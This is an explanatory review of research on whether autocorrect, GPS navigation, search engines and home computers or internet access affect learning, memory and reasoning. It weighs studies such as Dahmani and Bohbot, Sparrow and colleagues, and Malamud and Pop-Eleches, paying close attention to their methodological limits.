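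Newspapers and websites took a stronger claim from an Australian study. *Mobile telephone use is associated with changes in cognitive function* (Abramson, Benke and colleagues, 2009) reports computerised tests of memory, attention and reaction time in 317 Melbourne pupils aged 11 to 14. Those who used their phones more were faster on some tests but less accurate. Michael Abramson, who led the study, suspected that phones, and predictive text in particular, were "training them to be fast but inaccurate" (quoted in Gizmodo).

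The study could not show this, because the researchers used a questionnaire that counted calls and text messages but did not ask pupils about predictive text. The pupils sent and received only about eight texts a week on average, which is not much training. The researchers also measured everyone only once, so impulsive children may simply have used their phones more.

Thomas, Benke and colleagues (2010) retested 236 of the pupils a year later in *Use of mobile phones and changes in cognitive function in adolescents*. Increased phone use was associated with some changes, mostly in speed rather than accuracy. But the pupils whose use had increased were mainly those who had used phones least at the start. Thomas and colleagues thought the pattern might reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high measurements to move towards the average when repeated, whatever happens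 in between. A later study of phone use in primary-school children made 26 comparisons and found four significant associations, which did not all point in the same direction.

### Years of autocorrect

The longest of these studies of children lasted about a year, and most of the research on texting comes from a period when phones rarely corrected children's spelling. Textism use among Australian first-year university students fell over four years as newer predictive software spread. A child with a smartphone today may write hundreds of words a week that autocorrect has corrected, which is very different from sending "CU L8R" on a basic phone at the weekend.

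In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach*, Siddiqui, Cavez and colleagues (2025) describe a spellchecker they built that turns an error into a short lesson on the word's meaning, structure, origin and related words. For "definately", the lesson could point to "finite". They report that the program fitted professional practice when speech-language pathologists and learners tried it, but they did not test whether children who use it for a year become better spellers.

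No trial appears to have compared children who write with autocorrect and similar children who write without it over several years. None of the experiments on spelling tools tested whether general reasoning suffered. This lack of studies does not show that autocorrect has no effect. Handwritten work and spelling tests may make up for whatever practice autocorrect removes, in which case a loss would appear only in schools that had dropped both.

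## GPS and learning the layout of places

Autocorrect changes what people have already typed, but GPS tells them where to turn before they have tried to find the way themselves. Nearly all the research on how this affects navigation skill has tested adults, so it bears on children only indirectly. Selection is also a problem, as in surveys of pupils' AI use, because people who use GPS more may have differed in navigation skill to begin with.

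### Two ways of finding a route

A child who walks to school every day can learn the way as a chain of actions: left at the bakery, straight on at the lights, right at the church. Psychologists call this a stimulus-response strategy. It takes little thought, but it fails if roadworks close the street by the bakery. The child can instead form a cognitive map by learning where the bakery, the church and the school are in relation to one another. With this map, the child can cut across the park without having gone that way before.

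*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reviews evidence that these strategies rely on different parts of the brain. Cognitive maps depend on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events. Learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to the hippocampal circuit impairs map learning but spares learned turns, and damage to the caudate circuit does the reverse.

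A phone with GPS finds the user's location, plans the route and announces each turn. The user only has to match each instruction to a street corner, which is much closer to a stimulus-response strategy than to building a mental map. Javadi and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned people's brains while they watched films of journeys through Soho in London, which they had studied on foot the day before. In half the films they chose the way at each junction, and in the other half they were told which button to press. The hippocampus was less active when they followed instructions.

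### What people learn from one journey

Münzer and colleagues (2012) found that people who followed turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people who used a map or a compass display, but learned less about the layout of the area. Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, found that people also learned a route less well from a smartphone map than from a paper one.

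In the best-known experiment, from 2008, Toru Ishikawa and his colleagues had people walk six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or with no aid after an experimenter had shown them the way. The GPS users were later less accurate at drawing the routes and judging directions than the people with no aid. But the people with no aid had already walked each route once, and the extra practice could account for some of the difference.

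*Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) found no such disadvantage among 195 pedestrians, some of whom had turn-by-turn directions and others only a picture of the route on a phone map. The two groups did not differ significantly in wrong turns, in how often they looked at their phones, or in how well they drew the route afterwards. In both groups the phone chose the route, which may matter more than the spoken instructions.

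The larger worry is that years of navigating by GPS make people worse at learning any new place, even with the phone switched off. Learning little about one neighbourhood on one trip does not mean a person has lost any ability.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

To test this, Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and used detailed interviews to estimate how many hours each had ever used GPS. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes on a computer without any aid.

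One maze had twelve paths leading out from a central platform, with pyramids, trees and mountains in the distance. The player saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. One player might learn that the object was a little to the right of the pyramids, while another might learn to go left on seeing the pyramids. Both methods work until the experimenter pairs the paths differently, so that a path that used to be on the left is now on the right. Players who learned the location still find the object, but players who learned to go left make mistakes. The other maze had eight paths, and after finishing it the drivers drew a map and described the landmarks they had noticed.

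Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did worse on the first trial after the paths changed (a correlation of −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). They also drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but did not take significantly longer to learn either maze. Total hours of driving were unrelated to any of the scores, so driving experience does not explain the pattern.

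These correlations account for 5 to 7% of the differences between people, a share found by squaring them. They are also less certain than the paper's confidence intervals imply, because Dahmani and Bohbot expected GPS to do harm and so used one-tailed intervals. The usual two-sided 95% interval for a correlation of −0.22 among 50 people runs from about −0.47 to +0.06, so it includes the possibility of no relationship.

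### The thirteen who came back

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back. They had not planned a follow-up, many of the drivers had moved away, and only 13 returned. The scores of those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more steeply. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in score was −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for the second trial after the paths changed.

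A correlation of −0.68 is large, but its confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so GPS use could account for anywhere from 1% to 83% of the differences in how much people changed. The result also depends on which trials are counted. The correlation was 0.05 for the first trial after the change and −0.15 for both trials together (interval −0.72 to +0.50).

Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for these 13 people. Seven were significant, all in the direction of harm. That is more than chance would usually produce, though many of the measures overlap. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be large to count as significant, so the significant ones probably exaggerate the true relationship. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

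### Which came first?

The correlation could arise because people who navigate poorly use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this with a questionnaire in which people rate their own sense of direction. They reason that if weak navigators turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users should rate themselves as worse. Among the 50 drivers, hours of GPS use and self-rating were unrelated (0.07). Among the 13, a change in self-rating was not significantly related to GPS use either.

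This argument has two weaknesses. The correlation among the 13 was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to +0.98, so the true correlation could be almost anything. The questionnaire was also a poor measure of how well these drivers navigated. Their self-ratings were unrelated to every score in the eight-path maze, and people who rated themselves highly did worse on the second trial of the other maze. Drivers who navigated badly without realising it could have started using GPS habitually, perhaps because they kept arriving late, and the questionnaire would not have shown it.

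Other studies have found the link that did not appear in Montreal. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, pooled the available research and found that people who use GPS more tend to rate their own sense of direction lower, with a correlation of −0.25.

If GPS weakens navigation, future heavy users should start out navigating as well as future light users and then fall behind, and people given GPS at random should get worse at navigating without it. If instead weak navigators choose GPS, future heavy users should be worse from the start, and giving people GPS at random should not change how well they navigate. Both explanations could also be true. A nervous navigator might use GPS, get less practice and become even more nervous.

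Few studies can show whether GPS use weakens navigation or weaker navigators use GPS more. In the closest to a direct test, Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) had people use GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week. After three months, their ability to find their way had not changed significantly. But three months is short, and Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias. Ishikawa (2019) found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after he allowed for their self-rated sense of direction and their scores on spatial tests. That makes reverse causation less likely, though his navigation test had only three trials.

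### Mixed results elsewhere

Miola and colleagues found 23 studies and could pool results from 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of an environment, measured by tasks such as pointing towards landmarks or drawing a map. Its correlation with wayfinding, or how well people reached a destination, was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to +0.41. Most of the wayfinding studies let people use GPS during the test, so they measured assisted performance. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

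Findings on how GPS affects people's knowledge of an environment vary with the type of study. All five correlational studies found that people who used GPS more knew less. Of the six experiments that compared people given GPS with people given something else, two found that GPS users learned less, two found no difference and two found that they learned more. One of the two favourable experiments let people keep GPS during the test, and the other found a gain on only one of several measures. The mixed experimental results suggest that GPS use does not fully explain the correlations, but most of the experiments lasted a single session and could not show the effect of years of use.

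Some studies find no difference in spatial ability between people who rely more on GPS and those who rely on it less. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, tested 108 Chinese students. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were as fast and accurate as the others at rotating shapes in their heads and at finding a building on a map after seeing it in a street scene. The groups differed only in where and how often they looked, mainly on maps of a city. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that older people who used GPS more had less confidence in their sense of direction but did not navigate measurably worse.

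It may also matter what people use GPS for. Chuanxiuyue He and Mary Hegarty found in 2020 that people who felt dependent on GPS were more anxious about getting lost and explored less. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He, Hegarty and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed 249 people, mostly students, about four uses: following turn-by-turn directions, looking over a route before leaving, checking traffic, and finding a petrol station or café on the way. People who rated their sense of direction lower tended to use turn-by-turn directions more (a correlation of −0.46 between rating and use), but the ratings were not reliably related to planning routes or checking traffic. People also reported using GPS less in places they knew, whether or not they thought they were good navigators.

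Topete and colleagues also had 61 of these people learn the layout of a virtual campus. Those who felt more need for GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with how often they used turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not significant (−0.23). This fits the idea that weak navigators choose GPS because they get lost easily, but the sample is too small to show that the two correlations differ.

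### Does navigation skill depend on practice?

GPS could weaken navigation skills only if they depend on practice. The strongest evidence that practice matters comes from London taxi drivers, who must learn about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest to get a licence. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned the brains of 79 male trainees at the start of training and most of them again three or four years later. They also scanned 31 men who were not training.

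At the start, the groups did not differ in memory, IQ or brain structure. By the end, grey matter volume at the back of the hippocampus had increased in the 39 trainees who had qualified and returned for testing, but not in the 20 who returned after failing to qualify or in the comparison group. The new drivers had become better than the comparison group at judging distances between London landmarks, but worse at remembering a complicated drawing after half an hour.

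The successful trainees had studied for about 35 hours a week and the others for about 17, so the two groups were not formed at random. Woollett and Maguire also suggest that some people's brains may change more readily. The study shows that years of intense learning can change an adult's hippocampus. It does not show that an hour of GPS a week has the opposite effect, although earlier work found that retired taxi drivers' brains and memories looked more like other people's.

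Childhood experience also seems to affect navigation ability. Coutrot, Manley and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy of city street networks is associated with future spatial navigation ability*, analysed 397,162 people in 38 countries who had played a mobile game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to checkpoints. People who grew up outside cities did 0.13 SD better on average than those who grew up in them. The gap was 0.19 SD in the United States, equivalent to about four years of ageing, and there was no clear gap in Romania.

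Coutrot and colleagues think that street layout explains the difference between countries. Many American cities have a regular grid, which is easy to navigate, while older European cities have streets running in all directions. The more regular the street layouts of a country's ten largest cities, the worse its city-raised players did compared with those raised elsewhere (a correlation of −0.60 across countries). On the game's most regular levels, however, city-raised players from countries with grid-like cities did slightly better than others from the same country. *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate* (Spiers, Coutrot and Hornberger, 2022) describes a follow-up in which the place where people grew up predicted their skill but their current home did not.

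These players chose to download a game, and rural and urban families differ in many ways. The researchers allowed for age, gender and education but did not know which city anyone came from. Still, selection alone would not easily explain why city people did better on regular levels and worse on irregular ones. If the effect is real, a child who rarely has to work out a route may navigate less well as an adult. But the effect is small even after a whole childhood, which suggests that GPS would not do severe harm in the same way.

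### Directions that leave something to learn

Navigation systems could point out more of the surroundings. Klaus Gramann and his colleagues (2017) had people drive through a simulated city while listening to either ordinary directions or directions that also described a landmark at each turn. Those who heard about the landmarks remembered them better, although nobody had asked them to learn the route. Anna Wunderlich and Gramann later found a similar benefit among people walking through a real city. These experiments do not show that people built better cognitive maps, because remembering a landmark at a turn is only part of knowing how a district is laid out.

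In *This is not the way*, Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025) found that constant cues to direction did not help people learn the layout of a virtual environment. People may need to use such information to make their own decisions in order to learn from it. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, but better map users may be more likely to use GPS that way.

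### Children and travelling alone

Miola and colleagues excluded studies of people under 16, and few such studies exist. In Slovenia, researchers watched 122 ten-year-olds walk one at a time through an unfamiliar suburb of Ljubljana. The children made fewer mistakes and needed less help with a mobile navigator than with a paper map, even if they had never used a navigator before and had seen only a two-minute demonstration. However, the study measured how well they found their way with an aid, not whether they learned the layout. In a German study of young people, *Veränderung der Raumorientierungsqualität durch digitale Karten versus analoge Karten* (Vetter and Barnikel, 2014), those with paper maps located a set of objects faster than those with digital maps.

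Children were losing practice at finding their way long before they had smartphones. In surveys of English primary-school pupils, the share whose parents let them travel home from school alone fell from 86% in 1971 to 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. Antonella Rissotto and Francesco Tonucci found in 2002 that Roman schoolchildren who walked to school alone could draw their route and neighbourhood better than those who went with an adult. Here too the causation could run either way, because parents may wait until children know the route before letting them walk alone.

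GPS could help or hinder children in learning the layout of places. A child who follows a phone to a friend's house works out less of the route than one who has to find the way alone. But parents may let a child with a phone go out when they would otherwise drive, and a walk with GPS probably teaches more about a neighbourhood than a ride in the back of a car. The effect depends on what the child would have done without the phone, and studies of adult drivers cannot show that.

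Older drivers who use GPS today learned to navigate before it existed, and most people in their twenties in these studies began using it as teenagers or adults. Topete and colleagues suggest that starting earlier, around or before driving age, might do more harm, but they did not test this. No study appears to have measured children's navigation before they got a phone, recorded how they travelled afterwards, and tested them again years later without the phone. It is even less certain whether weaker navigation would affect other kinds of reasoning. One earlier study linked frequent GPS use to poorer mental rotation, but Topete and colleagues found no significant link in 188 students, and neither did Yan and colleagues.

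## Search engines, memory and overconfidence

Search engines let people answer a question without remembering the answer, much as GPS lets them reach a place without learning the way. Researchers have made three separate claims about the effects of searching, which are often lumped together in headlines as the "Google effect". People may remember where to find a fact but forget the fact itself, they may mistake what they can look up for what they know, and they may stop trying to remember before they search. Experiments support these claims to different degrees, and almost all of the experiments tested adults.

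### Remembering the folder and forgetting the fact

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how couples and colleagues share the work of remembering, which he called transactive memory. A man may not know a friend's birthday, for example, but know that his wife does. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments with American undergraduates that tested whether people use computers in the same way.

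In one experiment, 60 students read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save their typing, and half believed it would erase it. All of them then wrote down as many statements as they could remember, without access to what they had typed. Those who expected the computer to erase everything recalled about 30% of the statements, while the others recalled about 20%. Asking students to memorise the statements made little difference.

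In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders, with names such as FACTS and DATA. Students later recalled 23% of the statements but named the right folder for 49%. This result is the main source of the popular claim that people now remember where information is instead of the information itself.

The two tests were not equally hard, though. Students had to recall the statements without a prompt, while the folder questions reminded them of the statement (which folder held the one about the ostrich?) and had only six possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The British Psychological Society also pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that students might have done the same if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends.

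### What failed to replicate

When sceptics say that the Google effect did not replicate, meaning that other researchers repeated the study without getting the same result, they are usually referring to a different experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. After hard questions, they took about 0.12 seconds longer to respond to computer words such as "Google" than to other words. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer had made the students think of computers, which distracted them from the colours.

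Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 published experiments and found the original effect in 13. The colour experiment was one of the eight that did not replicate. Its effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original and 0.05 among the 234 people in the replication, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

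Betsy Sparrow objected that her students had memorised a new six-digit number before every word, while people in the replication kept one number in mind for a whole block of words. She also thought that computer words chosen in 2006 were out of date. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed both the memory task and the words and tested 117 people in Germany. After hard questions, the 89 people he analysed, all 44 or younger, took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. He also noted that the comparison featured in the original paper used only four words, two of them "Google" and "Yahoo", and that the paper did not explain the choice. There is no good reason to believe that a hard question automatically makes people think of the internet.

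Neither team repeated the experiments on saving. Schooler and Storm did in 2021, and found that students remembered less of what a computer had saved, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked. A second experiment with statements on ten different topics produced the same result. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out that the original study had no practice round, so it is unclear why students needed one here. The saving effect is probably real, but it depends on people trusting the computer.

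Saving files can also help memory. Stone and Storm found in 2015 that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second file. This benefit, too, disappeared when people thought the computer might lose the saved file.

None of these experiments involved an actual search. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, in which some people looked up answers with Google while others read the answers on a screen. The readers learned more, even though the searchers had found the right information. Searching takes more effort than reading, but choosing search terms and scanning results aren't known to strengthen memory for a fact the way trying to recall it does.

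### An average of very different studies

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, covering 30,889 people aged 12 to 89, and reported a moderate average effect. Individual results ranged from −0.85 SD to +4.38 SD (positive numbers mean a stronger Google effect), though few real effects in psychology are close to 4 SD.

The results vary so much partly because the studies measured different things. Besides the experiments on saving, the articles that Gong and Yang coded include comparisons of reading on screen and on paper, a study of how a nearby smartphone affects working memory, and research on adolescents whose internet use had become a problem. The average was 0.39 SD for measures of behaviour, 0.91 SD for people's confidence in their own minds, and 0.56 SD for laboratory tests of cognition, where the confidence interval included zero.

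Gong and Yang also conclude that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who already know a lot. But the analysis they report of what made effects larger or smaller covered factors such as age, sex, region and sample size, not device or prior knowledge. Only region made a significant difference. A parent cannot use their average to work out how much a search engine affects a child's memory.

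Not all correlations outside the laboratory suggest harm. *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* (2024) links more frequent use to better memory for past events, though this may be because people with good memories use the internet more.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

People often misjudge how much they know, and searching online seems to make this worse. *Searching for Explanations*, a 2015 paper by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, reported nine experiments on this. In the basic design, some adults looked up explanations online for questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without outside help, and the searchers rated themselves higher.

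The searchers rated themselves higher even when the other group read the same content for the same time, so the difference wasn't simply due to better explanations or more time on the task. They also seemed to be rating what they knew themselves, not what they could explain with a phone in their hand. When the researchers asked people to predict how active their brains would be while they answered, the searchers expected more activity. Searching did not make people more confident about everything. Their ratings also rose when the search had turned up no answer, which suggests that the act of searching matters more than what people find.

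In four later experiments, Eliseev and Marsh also found that people who searched for explanations rated their own explanatory ability higher than people who only read the same explanations (*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, 2023).

Adrian Ward's eight experiments, published in 2021 with 1,917 people, suggest why. People who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory than people who had relied on what they knew. They also wrongly predicted that they would do better on a later test without the internet. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, one experiment used a slowed version of Google that took 25 seconds to show answers. People who used this version were no more confident than people who had not searched.

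People normally realize they don't know something when they try to remember it and fail. A search engine usually gives them the answer before that happens. With a 25-second wait, people had time to try to remember the answer and notice that they could not. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that writes a fluent answer within seconds could have the same effect as a search engine, although Ward tested only search.

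These experiments measured ratings and predictions shortly after a search. They do not show that searching a lot makes people more overconfident over the years or leads them to study less. The effect would still matter to a pupil revising for an exam, who is likely to stop too early if they feel they know the material.

### Looking before trying

Searching once also makes people more likely to search again. Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin (2017) had people answer hard trivia questions, some from memory and some with Google. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use the internet. Those who had started with Google used it more and spent less time trying to remember first. About 30% of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory. The effect appeared within one session, but the experiment did not test how long it lasts.

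Someone who always searches first gets no practice at recalling. In *Answer first or google first?* (2021), Saskia Giebl, Elizabeth and Robert Bjork and their colleagues compared people who tried to answer before searching with people who searched straight away. Those who tried first remembered the information better. Both groups could use the internet, so the study suggests that the order in which people think and search affects how much they learn.

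Trying first can help even when people get the answer wrong. *Metacognitive awareness of the pretesting effect improves with self-regulation support* (Pan and Rivers, 2023) describes this "pretesting effect" as the benefit of being tested on material before learning it, provided one studies the correct answers afterwards. A pupil who guesses that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then learns it is Canberra, may remember Canberra better than one who simply read it.

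The benefit may be smaller in ordinary teaching. *Prequestions do not enhance the benefits of retrieval in a STEM classroom* reports that asking students questions before a lesson did not add to the benefit of testing them on the material afterwards. If a class already has regular quizzes, making pupils guess before they search may add little. Pupils who work mostly at home with a phone beside them have more to gain, but they have no teacher there to make them guess first.

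### Eleven years of homework

The closest precedent for AI homework help comes from a study of university lecture courses by Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of Rutgers University. They compared the online homework and exams of 2,433 students in 12 courses over 11 years. The exams covered the same facts and principles as the homework, so the researchers could check whether students who had answered a homework question correctly also knew the answer later.

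Glass and Kang found that more and more students did better on their homework than on the related exam questions. The share who did not benefit from answering homework questions correctly rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. For example, a student who copies his answers might get 95% on the homework but 65% on the exam, while a student who works out her own answers might get 60% on the homework, learn from her mistakes and score 75% on the exam.

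In the last two years of the study, the researchers also asked students how they did their homework. Those who said they came up with their own answers benefited from the homework, and those who said they copied answers from another source did not. This fits the experiments on retrieval practice, since students who copy an answer don't practice retrieving it. The timing also fits, since between 2008 and 2017 smartphones became common and it became much easier to find the answer to almost any homework question online.

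Other explanations are possible. Later classes may have studied less for exams, which would have lowered their exam scores even if they had done their homework honestly. Students may have copied answers passed on from earlier years, without using a search engine. Those who admitted copying may have been less interested in the course and might have done just as badly on the exam if they had done the homework themselves. Glass and Kang had no information on how earlier students did their homework, so they cannot show that copying increased at the same rate as the gap between homework and exam scores.

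Some students will always do better on homework than on an exam by luck, but luck should not make their share grow from year to year. Copying is the most likely explanation for much of the increase, though the record alone cannot prove it. The record also does not show that students who copied did worse than they would have by skipping the homework. A student who copies may learn nothing from the homework, and the high mark makes that harder for the student and teacher to notice.

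The blog Learning & the Brain concluded from the study that teachers should have students practise recall in class, where they can check that it happens. The study's data end five years before ChatGPT's release, and students using search engines at the time usually had to find an existing answer to copy. A chatbot can write an answer to the exact question, even if no one has asked it before.

### What children make of the internet

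The experiments by Sparrow, Fisher, Ward, Storm and Giebl all tested adults, many of them undergraduates, and Glass and Kang's students were at university. Camerer and colleagues deliberately left experiments on children out of their replication project. There is some direct evidence from children on one of the three claims, the finding mentioned earlier that even five-year-olds remember less of what they expect to have available later. But those children were expecting to see a picture again, not using a search engine.

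Most of the research on children and the internet is about whom they believe. Judith Danovitch, a developmental psychologist at the University of Louisville, and Reem Alzahabi found in 2013 that when two computers gave different names for an unfamiliar object, preschool children tended to believe the one that had named familiar objects correctly. In a 2019 study by Danovitch, Fuxing Wang and Yuhong Tong, Chinese children aged about five to eight tended to trust a teacher over the internet when the two disagreed.

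In 2019, Danovitch reviewed research on children up to the age of eight. According to Gong and Yang, she found that young children's experience shapes their ideas about the internet, so some think it is only for playing games. They are also slower than adults to trust what they find online, and so less likely to rely on it for answers. This wariness may protect them for a while, but it may have changed since 2019, because a child who cannot yet type can now ask a chatbot a question aloud and get a confident reply.

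Children overestimate what they know even without a search engine. Candice Mills and Frank Keil (2004) asked children in kindergarten, Grade 2 and Grade 4 how well they understood devices such as a toaster, then asked them to explain how the devices worked. The older children lowered their ratings after trying to explain, as adults do. The kindergartners, who were about five or six, were much less likely to notice how little they could explain.

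Children who don't notice when their own explanation has failed might be less affected by searching than adults, because they were already overconfident. Or they might be more affected, because even trying to explain something and failing would not correct their overconfidence. Repeating Fisher's experiment with eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds would be cheap and would show which is true. Trials of home internet access cannot show this, because they measure broader outcomes such as school marks.

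### Why some facts need to be in the head

Children use what they know to understand what they read, though they don't need to memorise trivia such as the dialling code for Antarctica, one of the statements Sparrow used.

In 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie found that knowing about baseball helped pupils understand a passage about the game more than being a good reader did. They tested 64 American pupils in Grades 7 and 8, choosing good and poor readers who knew either a lot or a little about baseball. The pupils read an account of half an inning, acted it out with small figures on a model field and retold the story. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did much better than good readers who knew little about it.

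A search engine would have told the good readers what a double play is, but they would have had to stop reading to look up each unfamiliar term. They would also have had to know what to look up, which is hard for a child who has misunderstood a passage without realising it. Adults who have just been searching seem especially likely to think they understand.

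## Computers and internet at home: what happens over years

Most of the experiments on search engines tested adults for only one or two sessions. Economists have studied children over longer periods, after their families got a home computer or an internet connection. Surveys of these families can't easily separate the effect of the computer from that of family background, because parents who buy a computer tend to be richer and better educated than parents who do not. The best studies avoid this problem because a lottery or an income limit decided which children got a computer. Most of these studies assessed the children within about a year, but one followed pupils and schools in rural Peru for ten years.

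### Lotteries and cut-offs

In a lottery, researchers give computers to randomly chosen children from a group who all lack one. If there are enough children, the winners and losers will be alike on average in income, ability, motivation and traits nobody measured. If their marks later differ by more than luck would explain, the computer caused the difference.

Governments more often give computers to families below a certain income. These families are poorer than the rest, so comparing all recipients with all non-recipients would be unfair. But families just below the limit are nearly identical to families just above it, so researchers can compare those, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Few families have incomes exactly at the limit, so researchers plot children's results against family income on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the limit.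 The method fails if families can adjust their income to qualify, and the result can depend on how far from the limit the researchers look.

### Computer vouchers in Romania

In 2008 the Romanian government offered low-income families with children in education a voucher worth 200 euros, enough for a basic computer. There were 52,212 eligible applicants and money for 35,484 vouchers, which went to the poorest. The cut-off was a monthly income of 62.58 lei (about $27) per family member. Families could not have aimed for this figure, because it depended on how many people applied.

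*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) uses interviews with 3,354 of the applicant families, held about a year later. Nearly all the children were aged 7 to 19, and their average age was 12. Families just below the cut-off were over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer than families just above it, and their children used computers about three hours more a week. Only 14% of all the families had internet access.

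The children whose families won vouchers had lower grades in maths, Romanian and English, by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on Romania's ten-point scale. But they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer knowledge and about 0.32 standard deviations higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Psychologists designed it to measure reasoning without relying on language or schooling.

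The fall in grades is better supported than the gain in reasoning. It appeared in most versions of the analysis, ranging from about a fifth to half a standard deviation (SD). Malamud and Pop-Eleches found a reasoning gain of 0.15 SD when they used families of all incomes and straight-line trends, but almost none when they used only families within 7.5 lei of the cut-off, a much smaller group. The reasoning test also draws partly on spatial ability, which some small laboratory studies suggest video games can train. Younger children appeared to gain more in reasoning, about 0.27 SD at seven compared with 0.09 SD at fifteen.

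Girls made up a smaller share of the children in families that had just qualified than in families that had just missed the cut-off, and girls got higher grades on average. Malamud and Pop-Eleches allowed for each child's sex, so this difference probably does not explain the fall in grades.

About 37% of the families that missed out on a voucher had a computer anyway, and their children's grades were about a third of a point higher than those of children without one. A researcher who had compared these families in an ordinary survey might have concluded that computers raise grades, when the gap came from other differences between the families.

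Malamud and Pop-Eleches also interviewed 647 families who had applied four years earlier, in 2005. The winners' children again had lower grades, which the researchers took as a sign that the effect lasts. But their maths grades were only 0.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to +0.3. Also, most of the families who lost in 2005 could have won a voucher in the next two rounds, when nearly every applicant did. For both reasons, this follow-up cannot show whether the harm lasted.

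### A lottery in California

Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, describe a lottery among 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home. The pupils attended 15 Californian schools, and most were aged about 12 to 14. The researchers gave 559 of them a refurbished computer in the autumn. They gave the others one at the end of the school year, after comparing the two groups. At the time of the comparison, 81% of the winners said they had a computer at home, as did 26% of the others.

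The winners used computers about 2.5 hours more a week, including an extra 0.8 hours each for schoolwork and games. Their grades were 0.02 points lower (confidence interval −0.10 to +0.06) on a four-point scale where a B and a B+ are 0.33 points apart. On the state's standardised tests, which measure unassisted skill, they scored 0.05 SD lower in English and 0.06 SD lower in maths, but both confidence intervals (about −0.16 to +0.05) included zero.

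These figures compare all pupils due a computer in the autumn with all those who were not. Some pupils who lost the lottery bought one during the year, so the effect of having a computer could be up to about twice as large. Among pupils who had one only because they won, a loss of nearly 0.3 SD is barely possible, but about 0.1 SD is most likely. Fairlie and Robinson did not make this adjustment, because the losers who got computers did so at different times in the year and some winners who had one reported that they did not. Their study rules out a very large loss, but not a modest one.

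### Internet and laptops in Peru

A home computer without the internet differs greatly from the devices children use now. In Lima, Ofer Malamud and three colleagues gave laptops to 540 children chosen at random from 2,457 in Grades 3 to 5 at low-achieving state schools. A year later they gave free high-speed internet to about 350 of the 540, also chosen at random. They also showed the children how to use educational websites such as Khan Academy and Wikipedia.

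*The Effect of Home Computers and the Internet on Children's Human Capital* (Malamud, 2019) found that about five months after the internet arrived, children who had it scored 0.3 SD higher on a test of internet skills than the other groups. Their maths and reading did not improve measurably compared with children who had no laptop, and the trial could rule out effects larger than 0.08 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in reading. There was also no significant difference on any of six cognitive tests, including Raven's matrices and tests of working memory and spatial reasoning. A second survey after the summer holiday, eight or nine months after the internet arrived, found no improvement either.

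The longest study concerns One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap laptops to schools in about 40 countries. Between 2006 and 2012, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean handed out nearly 10 million laptops through this and other programmes (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*). In rural Peru, researchers ran a cluster-randomised trial, in which they assigned whole schools at random. After fifteen months, they found no effect on achievement or enrolment, although pupils in the laptop schools did better on Raven's matrices (VoxDev, *One Laptop Per Child*).

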